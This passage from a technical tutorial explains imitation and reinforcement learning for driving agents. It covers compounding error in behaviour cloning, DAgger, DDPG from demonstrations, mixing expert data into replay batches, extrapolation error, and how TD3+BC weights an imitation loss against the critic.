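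Fifteen rounds is still about 15,000 labels. A second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., needed 5,000 labels per round, but a planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied them, so no person had to. A human driver has to give the right steering angle for a car that is already heading for the grass and doesn't respond to their steering. Much of what a professional does depends on feeling the car respond, so these labels may be worse evidence of the driver's preferences than ordinary laps. The driver also has to come back after every round of training, and someone has to let each partly trained policy drive, which is fine in a game but could be dangerous on a road.

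### Why continuous actions make it worse

The quadratic bound counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, even steering at 0.1003 when the expert steers at 0.1. With real-valued actions, $\epsilon$ is therefore usually close to 1 and the bound is useless. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for cloning with the loss $-\log\pi(a|s)$ that does not get worse as the horizon grows, but it has a similar problem. It works when the learner can give a high probability to the expert's exact action, as it can with chess moves or words, but no learner can do this for an exact steering angle.

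Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, analyse the continuous case under assumptions that look kind to the learner. The expert is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state. The learner receives $n$ noiseless recordings of $H$ steps each. It does not know the dynamics, which is to say how a state and an action produce the next state. The system is also exponentially stable. If two runs have states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$, then

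$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| ,$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In words, the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor at each step. This holds in open loop, when the actions do not depend on the state, and also in closed loop, when the expert is in control and reacting.

Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which smooth, deterministic imitators fail badly. A learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ reflects how smooth the expert's behaviour is and $k$ how many dimensions it depends on. But for any algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy, some problem in the family makes the policy's expected cost exceed the expert's by at least

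$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

$C_2$ is a constant, $L$ limits how fast the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that relationship can bend. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 131. If $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, making up for that factor takes roughly 17,000 times as many recordings. (The figure 1.05 belongs to the constructed problems. Nobody has measured it for a car.)

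The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections away from them. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional sketch,

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t ,$$

where $\rho$ is now greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know whether $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Close to zero, any smooth policy that holds the system at zero looks like $u = kx$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ in one system and by $k-\rho$ in the other. No value of $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1 in size, so whatever the learner picks, the deviation explodes in one of the two systems.

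The system in the sketch is unstable without control input, but the systems in the actual proof are not. An agent that applied no control to them would be safe, though it would not be imitating the expert. In simulations of this construction, random actions ended up with lower costs than every learned policy. During training, the cost of cloned policies rose while their loss on held-out expert data fell, so an engineer who watched only that loss would have thought training was going well.

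The bound depends on the kind of policy the learner produces, not on how it used the recordings. It therefore covers behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from the demonstrations) and offline reinforcement learning (which trains only on stored data), as long as the agent never acts in the environment during training. Knowing the reward doesn't help, because the whole family shares one cost function and the bound holds even if the learner is given that function from the start.

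For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound with $2^H$ in place of $1.05^H$. This bound applies to every kind of policy if the state has enough dimensions.

### Chunks, randomness and wider data

For stable systems, dropping one of the theorem's restrictions on the policy can help. *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that if the system is stable in open loop, suitable policies with long enough chunks keep the error over a whole run within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the run is. The chunks can be fairly short, but the agent must finish each one before replanning, because replanning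 at every step loses the benefit.

A robot arm often meets the stability condition, because a low-level controller pulls it towards the position the policy outputs. Fast driving seems unlikely to meet it, because at 50 metres per second, a car whose heading is off by one degree moves almost 90 centimetres sideways every second until the heading is corrected.

A *diffusion policy* produces an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages, so it can represent a choice between quite different actions. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, it accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks reduced the error further. The one-dimensional sketch suggests why randomness can help. If the policy picks $u = \rho x$ or $u = -\rho x$ with equal probability at each step, it has a one-half chance of cancelling the deviation completely, after which the deviation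 stays at zero. Otherwise the deviation more than doubles, but the probability of this happening many times in a row shrinks quickly. Such a policy may keep the system under control, but its actions would not be smooth.

Changing the data is more promising for a car. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning avoids exponential error when the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert's control is stabilising, even if the system is unstable without it. Disturbing the expert on purpose can produce such data. Zhang and colleagues analyse a procedure that adds random noise to the expert's action before it is carried out, but records the action the expert intended. The recordings then contain small deviations along with the expert's corrections. Some runs should stay free of noise, because the disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path.

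Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one recording session. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it did about as well as more complex methods that collect data over several rounds. However, the expert has to use controls that don't respond exactly as intended, and a driver who keeps correcting the steering may not drive in their usual style.

### Where DDPG stands

The theorem covers policies like a plain DDPG actor, which is deterministic and changes its action gradually as the state changes. A network of ReLU units is only approximately smooth, because the units have kinks. If engineers filled the replay buffer with an expert's laps and trained the actor without ever letting it drive, they would be in the situation Simchowitz and colleagues describe.

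Ordinary DDPG falls outside the theorem because the agent interacts with the environment. When the car drifts a metre to the left, the buffer records how it responds there, and the proof depends on the learner not having that information. Falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee success, and Simchowitz and colleagues leave the benefits and limits of interaction as an open question. The agent also needs some way to judge the new states it reaches, which the expert's labels provide in DAgger and the reward provides in DDPG.

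### Copying race drivers

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Imitating Human Race Driver Behavior*, Löckel, Peters and van Vliet (2020) wanted a model that drives like a particular person at the limits of grip, much the same goal as that of the engineers with the simulated Lexus. They used a modified version of a simple car-racing game, in which four ordinary drivers and one automatic controller each drove ten laps on five tracks as fast as they could.

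Their own method, ProMoD, uses no reward, but it breaks the task into parts. It fits a probability distribution to the lines a driver took around a track, and draws one line from that distribution as the target for the lap. At each step it plots a short path from the car's current position back to the target line. A neural network, trained on the same driver's recordings, turns that path and the car's motion into steering, throttle and braking. The comparison methods, plain cloning and a version of DAgger, used the same network design and the same total amount of data, but received the car's position on the track and the curvature ahead instead of a target line.

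On the track for which Löckel and colleagues report detailed results, ProMoD completed ten laps as each of the five drivers. Cloning and DAgger finished for Driver 1 and the automatic controller, but not for Drivers 2, 3 and 4. Löckel and colleagues suggest that the lack of a target line and less consistent demonstrations caused these failures. The analysis of DAgger assumes that the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, which human drivers don't do.

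Five judges, two drivers who knew the game and three vehicle engineers, then watched videos of equal numbers of human and computer laps. They misjudged 42% of the laps in the ProMoD set, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 22% for cloning and 24% for DAgger. The test was small, with 20 videos per method, and the judges only had to say whether a lap looked human, so a model could pass without driving like the person it was trained to imitate. Löckel and colleagues also compared lap times and how abruptly each driver steered and braked. They found no statistically significant differences between the four people and their models, though with ten laps per driver they could have detected only large ones.

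Another test reduced the tyres' grip to 90% without retraining. This matters because a stand-in test driver has to drive cars that differ from the one in the recordings. Given ten attempts per track, ProMoD finished every track for every driver except Driver 4, and it clearly beat the other two methods. So imitation without a reward can work even in fast driving, if engineers build in a way to return to the expert's line. However, ProMoD handles only tracks on which it has recordings, with no other cars around.

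### What more data buys

Recent studies of imitation on large driving datasets are more encouraging than the theory. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that when the model itself drives, the number of failures falls as a power law in training compute. Within one family of models, a closer match to recorded driving also went with fewer failures. Earlier studies often found no such link, but they compared different kinds of models. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and colleagues in which both the match to recorded driving and the model's own driving improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the dataset brought about the same gain.

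The content of the recordings also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random. This is consistent with the Super Tux Kart result, where extra laps of the same kind did not help.

A small project shows how much careful coverage can improve imitation. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) first trained a policy on about seven minutes of manual driving. It could follow the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. Kieto then wrote a program to record the simulator's autopilot making the turns available from each starting point on two small maps. The program placed the car off-centre by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, and kept a recording only if the car made a turn that was still needed. A policy cloned from about 3.3 hours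 of this data drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it.

At 20 decisions a second, an hour is 72,000 steps, so compounding error is not inevitable. But the conditions were easy. The car was alone on the road, the autopilot had driven at only 18 miles an hour, the policy received the path of the lane ahead from the simulator's map, and the expert was a program that could produce more data on demand. Kieto also watched these runs but did not log collision rates.

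That last point is the main obstacle to capturing one person's preferences. A company can pool recordings from thousands of drivers, but the result will tend towards their average style, so capturing a particular professional's style requires recordings of that professional. Person2Drive, a project on individual driving styles, needed 55 hours of recordings. Someone who wants a driver's reactions to rare events may also have to stage those events.

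### When to copy and when to let the agent practise

Cloning is a good choice when the recordings include many small deviations and recoveries, the system tolerates small errors, and the run is short or often returns to familiar states. Parking at low speed in a known garage is a plausible example. The theorem shows that a stable system alone is not enough. A long set of recordings is not enough either if they all follow the same path. If coverage is the only weakness and the expert is willing, adding noise during recording is usually easier to arrange than DAgger. DAgger makes more sense when the expert is a program or can label states with little effort.

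Training a clone before deciding is worthwhile because it takes little time and the clone can serve as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The clone should be tested by letting it drive, since its loss on recorded states won't show whether it can recover. Kieto proposes a suitable test but has not yet run it. The car starts 1 to 3 metres to one side of the lane centre, at an angle of up to 30 degrees. It recovers if it gets within half a metre and 5 degrees of the lane within five seconds and stays there for one second. If the clone recovers from the starting positions that matter, finishes full runs and satisfies the expert, adding a reward may only introduce new ways to fail.

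The agent needs to practise with a reward if small errors quickly become large ones, if it must handle cars or roads that the expert never drove, or if the expert has no time to label the agent's mistakes. An agent standing in for a professional driver at Fuji Speedway meets all three conditions. The reward does not have to fully describe good driving. Even with the two-term reward that Lu and colleagues used, an agent that has drifted towards the road edge can learn which way is worse.

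## Recording demonstrations and training the critic on them

An agent that practises with a reward can also learn from an expert's recordings. In DDPG, the simplest way is to put the expert's transitions in the replay buffer and train the critic on them along with the agent's own. This works only if the recordings describe the same problem that the agent faces, and raw driving data rarely do.

### From a recording to transitions

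A replay buffer holds transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, while a car's data logger typically stores speeds, positions and pedal readings against time. To convert the logged data into transitions, an engineer needs a value for every number in the agent's state. Subosits and colleagues trained the Lexus agent on four versions of the car with different tyre grip, and the state includes the car's settings, so the engineer needs the settings of the car that the professional drove on each recorded lap.

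The recorded actions have to be stored in the agent's units. Full throttle is 0.5 for the Lexus agent, so half throttle is 0.25. Storing half throttle as 0.5 would teach the critic that full throttle accelerates the car gently. Subosits and colleagues also set the agent's maximum steering angle about 30% above the largest recorded angle, so every recorded angle has an equivalent agent action. Pressing both pedals at once has no equivalent, but drivers do this only very briefly.

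Sometimes the recording lacks the action. In *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, Li and Okhrin (2021) trained DDPG on 24 minutes of real driving to follow another car. The data contained speeds and gaps between cars but no pedal positions, so Li and Okhrin made acceleration the agent's action and trained a second, small network to convert it into throttle and brake for the simulator.

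The next state $s'$ must be the state one *agent* step later. Suppose a logger records 100 states a second and the agent acts ten times a second. A car at a steady 50 metres per second earns 5 points per agent step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is $5/(1-0.99) = 500$. At the logger's rate it earns 0.5 points per step, and its value is only 50. If the engineer mixed the two, the critic would have to fit contradictory values to the same driving. The engineer should keep every tenth state, add up the reward in between, and store one action that would produce nearly the same motion.

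Demonstration logs don't include the written reward, so the engineer computes it for each transition with the same formula the agent uses. Li and Okhrin did this for their drivers. About half of the drivers' actions scored at least 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5 per step, but a large fraction scored zero. The engineer can use such scores to spot a formula that fits the demonstrations poorly before training starts. Subosits and colleagues, for example, extended the track limits to include any extra space the professional driver had used, because the formula would otherwise have penalised the demonstrations for leaving the track.

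Each recording also needs a label for why it ended. The critic's target should include the value of the next state if someone only switched off the logger, but not if the car crashed, because no further reward follows a crash.

### An expert who knows more than the agent

Even a perfectly converted recording can mislead the agent if the expert acted on information that the agent doesn't have. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) describes three such mismatches in the driving simulator CARLA, where a program with privileged information often serves as the expert. The program reacts to road users that the agent's sensors cannot detect. It has exact speeds and accelerations for other vehicles, so it can succeed with manoeuvres that are dangerous for anyone without that data. The agent also receives only a single target point for its route, which is too little to explain a complex manoeuvre across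 several lanes.

Suppose the expert brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van. The agent's state doesn't include the cyclist, so the buffer records a car braking on a clear road and losing a few metres of progress. The collision the expert avoided is not in the data, so the critic learns only that braking there reduces reward.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by having their human expert drive from the same picture that the agent receives. The picture shows a 40 by 40 metre area from above, with the car's speed displayed beside it. This gives the expert and the agent nearly the same information, but a person may drive differently from an overhead picture than from behind a windscreen. When the recordings are meant to capture someone's preferences, adding information to the agent's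 state is probably better than taking it away from the expert.

### DDPG from Demonstrations

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) introduced the practice of replaying demonstrations in DDPG in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*. They wanted a robot arm to push parts into sockets, a task where success is easy to define but a helpful reward is hard to write. When they rewarded only closeness to the goal, the arm quickly got stuck on the outside of the socket. Their method, DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD), instead uses a sparse reward of 10 points for a successful insertion and nothing otherwise.

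DDPGfD loads the expert's transitions into the buffer before training and keeps them forever. An ordinary buffer would discard them first, as its oldest entries. It then samples some transitions more often than others, according to a priority:

$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda_3 \big|\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i|\theta^Q)\big|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target when the algorithm last used transition $i$. The next term is large where the critic's estimate changes steeply with the action, and $\lambda_3$ sets its weight. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of selection, and $\epsilon_D$ is a bonus that only demonstrations receive. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

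$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3 .$$

Suppose one of the agent's transitions has a priority of 0.1, and an otherwise identical demonstration has a bonus of 1, for a total of 1.1. Its priority is 11 times as high, but the algorithm raises priorities to the power 0.3, so it draws the demonstration about twice as often ($11^{0.3} \approx 2$).

DDPGfD also multiplies each transition's loss by $w_i = 1/(N P(i))$, where $N$ is now the number of transitions in the buffer. The expert's transitions are still sampled more often, but each has a smaller effect, so the critic's expected loss is the same as under uniform sampling.

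The other important change concerns the critic's target. A demonstration lasts about 25 steps and earns reward only on the last one. With ordinary one-step targets, the value of success moves back through the recording one step at a time. DDPGfD adds targets that look $n$ steps ahead:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n Q'\big(s_{t+n}, \mu'(s_{t+n})\big).$$

With $n = 5$, the value would move back five steps at a time. This adds some bias, because the sum contains the rewards from the expert's next few actions, while the Q-value should be based on the actor's. The algorithm also makes 40 updates for every step of practice, to get more out of each transition.

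Vecerik and colleagues tested DDPGfD on four simulated tasks: inserting a peg, a computer hard drive, a springy plastic clip and a flexible cable. A person moved a real arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations of each task, which took 10 to 15 minutes. A controller made the simulated arm follow the real one using the same kind of action as the agent, so the recordings needed no conversion. DDPGfD outperformed plain DDPG on every task, even when DDPG had a carefully tuned reward that guided the arm to the socket. One demonstration was enough for the clip task. DDPGfD also learned that task on a physical arm, faster than DDPG did with the tuned reward, though only two runs tested this.

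The trained agents usually needed between a quarter and half as many steps as the demonstrator, which is a clear improvement for inserting a clip. This also shows that an agent can have 100 recordings of a person's slower movements permanently in its buffer and still not move like that person.

### How much of each batch should come from the expert

If demonstrations are just added to a large buffer, training batches will rarely include them. Subosits and colleagues had twelve human laps for the fastest version of the Lexus, or about 11,700 transitions. In a buffer that also held a million of the agent's transitions, a batch of 256 would contain three from the expert on average.

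Keeping the expert's data in a separate buffer and drawing a fixed share of each batch from it avoids this dilution. Subosits and colleagues did this and found that too large a share soon made training unstable. Li and Okhrin compared shares from 10% to 100%, each time starting with an agent that had already learned by practice. The agent got worse when trained on recordings alone but improved when trained on a mix of recordings and fresh practice. A share of 60% worked best, although they chose this figure by comparing agents on one 150-second drive.

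*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommends taking half of each batch from earlier data and half from the agent's practice. Its method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), is a version of SAC that samples this way. With the Lexus recordings and a full buffer, this split would replay each of the expert's transitions about 85 times as often as each of the agent's.

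On 21 simulated tasks with robot hands, walking robots and mazes, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, and on one door-opening task it scored 2.5 times the previous best. The exact share of earlier data in each training batch made little difference. A 25% share gave a marginally better final result on one walking task, but learning was slower and less consistent where rewards were sparse. Loading a large amount of mediocre data into a single buffer helped at first and then held the agent back, probably because each batch contained too little fresh experience. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

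Ball and colleagues stress that RLPD doesn't depend on the quality of the earlier data, which can be an expert's demonstrations or a large collection of poor attempts. That is convenient when the only aim is a higher return, but because RLPD handles both in the same way, it doesn't treat the expert's driving as the right way to drive.

Liu and colleagues adjust the shares during training. Let $\rho$ be the share of each batch that comes from the agent's own buffer. It starts at 0.3, and after every episode the algorithm updates it:

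$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \frac{1}{N_B}\,\mathbb{1}\Big(\sum_t r_t^{A} \ge \bar r^{E}\Big).$$

$N_B$ is the batch size, 64 in the experiment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent's total reward for the episode is at least the expert's average $\bar r^{E}$, and 0 otherwise. Within each buffer, the algorithm samples transitions with large actor and critic losses more often. The share $\rho$ can only rise, and it reaches 1 after 45 episodes at or above the expert's average, leaving no demonstrations in the batch.

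Liu and colleagues tested their agent at a roundabout with 100 other vehicles in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded 50 human demonstrations, which contained about 15,000 transitions. The agent controlled only the throttle and brake, while a conventional controller steered. It got through safely in 90% of tests, compared with 76% for SAC and 16% for behavior cloning, and its average return was 1,205, compared with the expert's 1,060. Each method was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck. The agent also used an imitation loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule.

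This rule phases out the demonstrations once the agent scores well, which is the wrong condition when the reward is incomplete. Liu and colleagues' reward has terms for speed, time, collisions and the distance to vehicles ahead, but none for smooth driving. If the expert drives smoothly, the agent can learn this only from the demonstrations, and the rule phases them out even if the agent scores well without driving smoothly.

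### Actions that nobody recorded

A critic can badly overrate actions that are missing from the data. Suppose that at one point on the track the recorded pedal positions all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and the critic's estimate rises from 470 to 480 across that range. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) demonstrates that neural networks tend to continue such a trend in a straight line. The estimate at full throttle, 0.5, would then be 500, but the true value might be 200 if full throttle sends the car off the track.

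The actor follows the critic's gradient towards full throttle, and the error then spreads to the previous step, because the critic's target there uses the action the actor would take next, regardless of what the expert did. With a reward of 5, that target becomes $5 + 0.99 \times 500 = 500$, when it should be about 203. TD3 was designed to reduce this kind of overestimation, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the problem is harder when an agent learns only from stored data, because the overrated action may not be in the data.

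Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained DDPG on a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, without letting the new agent practise. The agent soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Li and Okhrin had a similar failure when they trained DDPG from scratch on their human recordings alone.

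Practice provides a correction. An agent that can drive will try full throttle, leave the track and store the result, which brings the estimate down. But this doesn't always happen fast enough. Ball and colleagues found that SAC with equal shares could still diverge on difficult tasks, and their remedy was *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed size. If $w$ is the vector of weights in the critic's last layer, then

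$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|$$

for every action, including those that nobody recorded. When Ball and colleagues cut the data for their robot-hand tasks to 22 expert demonstrations, RLPD still outperformed earlier methods. Without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of these tasks.

Other methods make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the critic's estimates for the actor's proposed actions relative to those for recorded actions. *RankQ* (2026) warns that this penalty has no limit, so long training can push the estimates far too low. It also describes a calibrated version that prevents this. *SMAC* (2026) lists keeping the actor close to the recorded actions and excluding unrecorded actions from the critic's targets as two more options.

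Layer normalisation leaves the agent free to depart from the expert's actions, which Ball and colleagues consider an advantage. Pessimism may keep the agent close to the expert for a while, because it favours actions that are already in the data. But once the agent's own driving enters the data, pessimism favours those actions too.

### Current practice

Recent methods often train the actor by cloning before reinforcement learning starts. If the critic still has random weights at that point, its gradients are meaningless and can make the actor lose what it learned from the expert. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) call this "unlearning" in *XQCfD*. Their method first trains both the actor and the critic on the demonstrations, then draws half of each batch from the demonstrations, as RLPD does. It also uses a form of imitation loss that penalises the actor for moving away from the cloned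 policy.

Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, such as hammering a nail and making coffee. Each task came with 200 demonstrations, except for stacking three blocks, which had 1,000. XQCfD started at about the clone's level and improved from there with little unlearning. On a task of picking up and placing a can, the strongest alternatives needed about a million more steps of practice to catch up. Only XQCfD had any success at coffee-making and three-block stacking, though it improved on the clone by just 10% on stacking. It also had little advantage on two tasks where the clone succeeded only 20–30% of the time. The comparison with RLPD is less certain, because they could not find settings that made RLPD work on one of the three groups of tasks.

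Without the penalty, the agent completely unlearned the expert's behaviour on 6 of the 11 tasks and never recovered, even though the actor still started as a clone, the critic still had its early training, and half of every batch still came from the expert. These tests measured success and speed rather than style, but they show that replaying demonstrations doesn't keep an actor doing what the expert did.

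### What the critic learns from an expert

The critic's target does not depend on whether the expert or the agent was driving. Suppose that in the same state the expert turns the wheel gently and the agent jerks it. If both earn 5 points and reach next states that the critic values at 480, both actions get a target of 480.2 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent's action earns 5.1 points instead, its target is 480.3, and the critic ranks it above the expert's. Training on more of the expert's laps would only make that ranking more accurate.

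The critic's training targets leave out $g$, the missing part of the reward. Demonstrations can help the agent find behaviour with a high return, but they don't change which behaviour has the highest return under the written reward. Once the agent outscores the expert on that reward, the demonstrations mainly give the critic examples of actions with lower returns.

With Li and Okhrin's reward, replay can even count against an expert. Their formula sets the ideal gap to a stationary car ahead at 2 metres and gives almost no reward for a gap of 5 metres, which the driver may well prefer. Li and Okhrin describe low-scoring human actions as negative incentives that help to exclude undesirable behaviour, but this is reasonable only if those actions really are undesirable. They acknowledge that people don't use this reward when they drive, and suggest inferring the drivers' own reward from the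 recordings.

Some of the expert's style may survive anyway. If several ways of driving score equally well, an agent that learned from the expert's laps may settle on the expert's way. Training may also stop before the agent finds a higher-scoring one. Neither effect is reliable, and sharing the professional's laps with the Lexus agent barely changed its driving. To preserve the expert's style, either the actor's loss or the reward has to favor driving like the expert.

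## Adding a supervised loss to the actor

Because the critic learns only from the written reward, an agent needs another signal to keep driving like the expert. One option is to add the behaviour-cloning loss to the actor's objective. The actor then moves towards actions with a high estimated return that are also close to the expert's. The loss keeps pulling the actor towards the expert even when the expert's actions earn less reward than the agent's, whereas replayed demonstrations stop helping at that point.

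### The combined objective

Each update uses two batches. $B$ contains $N$ transitions from the agent's replay buffer, and $B_E$ contains $M$ recorded states $s_j$ with the expert's actions $a_j$. The actor's weights $\theta^\mu$ should maximise

$$J(\theta^\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in B} Q\big(s_i,\mu(s_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j\in B_E}\big\|\mu(s_j)-a_j\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum is DDPG's usual objective, and the second is the imitation loss. The imitation weight $\lambda$ is the increase in estimated return that counts as much as reducing the squared distance by one. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is plain DDPG, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches behaviour cloning.

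The chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta^\mu} J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in B} \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}\nabla_{\theta^\mu}\mu(s_i) \;-\; \frac{2\lambda}{M}\sum_{j\in B_E}\big(\mu(s_j)-a_j\big)\nabla_{\theta^\mu}\mu(s_j).$$

Suppose both sums cover the same state with equal weight. The critic's slope then pushes the action one way, and the imitation loss pulls it back like a spring, harder the further it is from the expert's action $a_E$. The two balance when

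$$\mu(s) - a_E = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} .$$

Where the critic's estimate is the same for every action, the actor matches the expert exactly, however small $\lambda$ is. The actor therefore fully preserves expert preferences that don't reduce the reward. But the supervised loss has zero gradient at the expert's action, so if the critic's estimate slopes at all there, the actor moves some distance away.

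In code, one update looks like this:

```
B   = sample(agent_buffer, N)      # states, actions, rewards, next states
B_E = sample(demonstrations, M)    # states and expert actions only

# Critic: agent batch
y = B.r + gamma * (1 - B.terminal) * Q_target(B.s_next, mu_target(B.s_next))
critic_loss = mean((y - Q(B.s, B.a))**2)
update(critic, critic_loss)

# Actor: both batches
value     = mean(Q(B.s, mu(B.s)))                        # agent's states
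imitation = mean(squared_distance(mu(B_E.s), B_E.a))     # expert's states
update(actor, -value + lam * imitation)

move_target_networks()
```

The critic can also train on the expert's transitions. If it doesn't, the recordings need no rewards or next states, which saves much of the conversion work.

The imitation loss applies only to states in the expert's demonstrations. If the agent enters a corner 5 metres per second faster than the expert ever did, the demonstrations contain no action for that state, and the loss influences the agent's action only as far as the network generalises from the expert's slower entries.

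### One state, one steering angle

A single state is enough to show how the compromise works. Let the critic's estimate for steering angle $a$ be $-(a-0.5)^2$, so that the written reward favours 0.5. The expert steers 0.2. The actor maximises

$$-(a-0.5)^2 - \lambda(a-0.2)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{0.5+0.2\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A weight of 1 puts the agent halfway, at 0.35, and a weight of 4 puts it at 0.26. The remaining gap to the expert is $0.3/(1+\lambda)$, so the weight must be at least 29 to bring the agent within 0.01 of the expert, and no finite weight closes the gap.

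The square in the loss causes this. A penalty of $\lambda|a-0.2|$ would instead pull equally hard at every distance. The critic's slope at 0.2 is 0.6, so any $\lambda$ of at least 0.6 would hold the agent exactly at the expert's angle. However, this penalty has a kink at 0.2, which makes gradient steps overshoot back and forth.

The same reasoning shows how far the agent can depart from the expert. The best compromise $a_\lambda$ must score at least as well on the combined objective as the expert's own action, which incurs no penalty. Therefore

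$$(a_\lambda - a_E)^2 \le \frac{Q(s,a_\lambda)-Q(s,a_E)}{\lambda}.$$

If no action scores higher than the expert's, the agent imitates the expert. The more the agent can outscore the expert, the further it may depart from the expert's actions at the same $\lambda$. A fixed imitation weight therefore still pulls the agent toward the expert's preferences after it passes the expert's return, but the agent may give up some of them for a higher score.

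The combined objective also counts speed twice. If the expert wants $r + g$, the angle of 0.2 already reflects a trade-off between speed and smoothness. The critic's term then weighs speed against that choice again, so every finite $\lambda$ moves the agent towards more speed than the expert wanted. If the expert were faultless, copying would be the better rule in recorded states. The critic's term is worth keeping because experts make mistakes and the agent will reach states they never recorded.

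### Why TD3+BC divides by the critic's average

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, perhaps by measuring progress in decimetres. The ranking of the drives does not change, but the critic's estimates also become 10 times as large, and the compromise moves to

$$a = \frac{5+0.2\lambda}{10+\lambda}.$$

| Imitation weight $\lambda$ | Original reward | Reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
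| 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

With a weight of 1, the agent now steers at about 0.47, and the expert has lost most of its influence. A weight chosen for one reward is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another. The effect of a fixed weight can also change during training, because the critic's estimates start near zero and may reach several hundred.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this in TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to TD3. They point out that if actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4 per action coordinate, while the range of the critic's estimates depends on the reward. Their actor maximises

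$$\frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}\,Q\big(s,\mu(s)\big) - \big(\mu(s)-a\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 2.5 .$$

The algorithm computes the average in the denominator from each batch and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes both $Q$ and the average 10 times as large, so the factor cancels. A larger $\alpha$ means *less* imitation. The default of 2.5 is equivalent to giving the imitation loss a weight of $1/2.5 = 0.4$ relative to the normalised critic term.

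Papers differ on this notation. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) multiplies the cloning term by $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means more imitation in that paper. Anyone copying a weight from a paper should check which term it multiplies.

The normalisation corrects for multiplying the reward by a constant but not for adding one. In the steering example, the estimate for the expert's recorded action is −0.09. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the critic's term gets a weight of $2.5/0.09 \approx 28$ and the agent steers at 0.49. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 4.8 at every step of a drive that never ends adds 480 to every estimate without changing the ranking of actions. But because the average is now about 480, the weight on the critic's term falls to about 0.005 and the agent steers at 0.20. An engineer whose reward includes a large constant could unintentionally train an agent that nearly copies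 the expert.

Fujimoto and Gu designed TD3+BC for offline reinforcement learning, where the cloning term guards against extrapolation error. That protection matters less once the agent can interact with the environment, but an incomplete reward still needs correcting.

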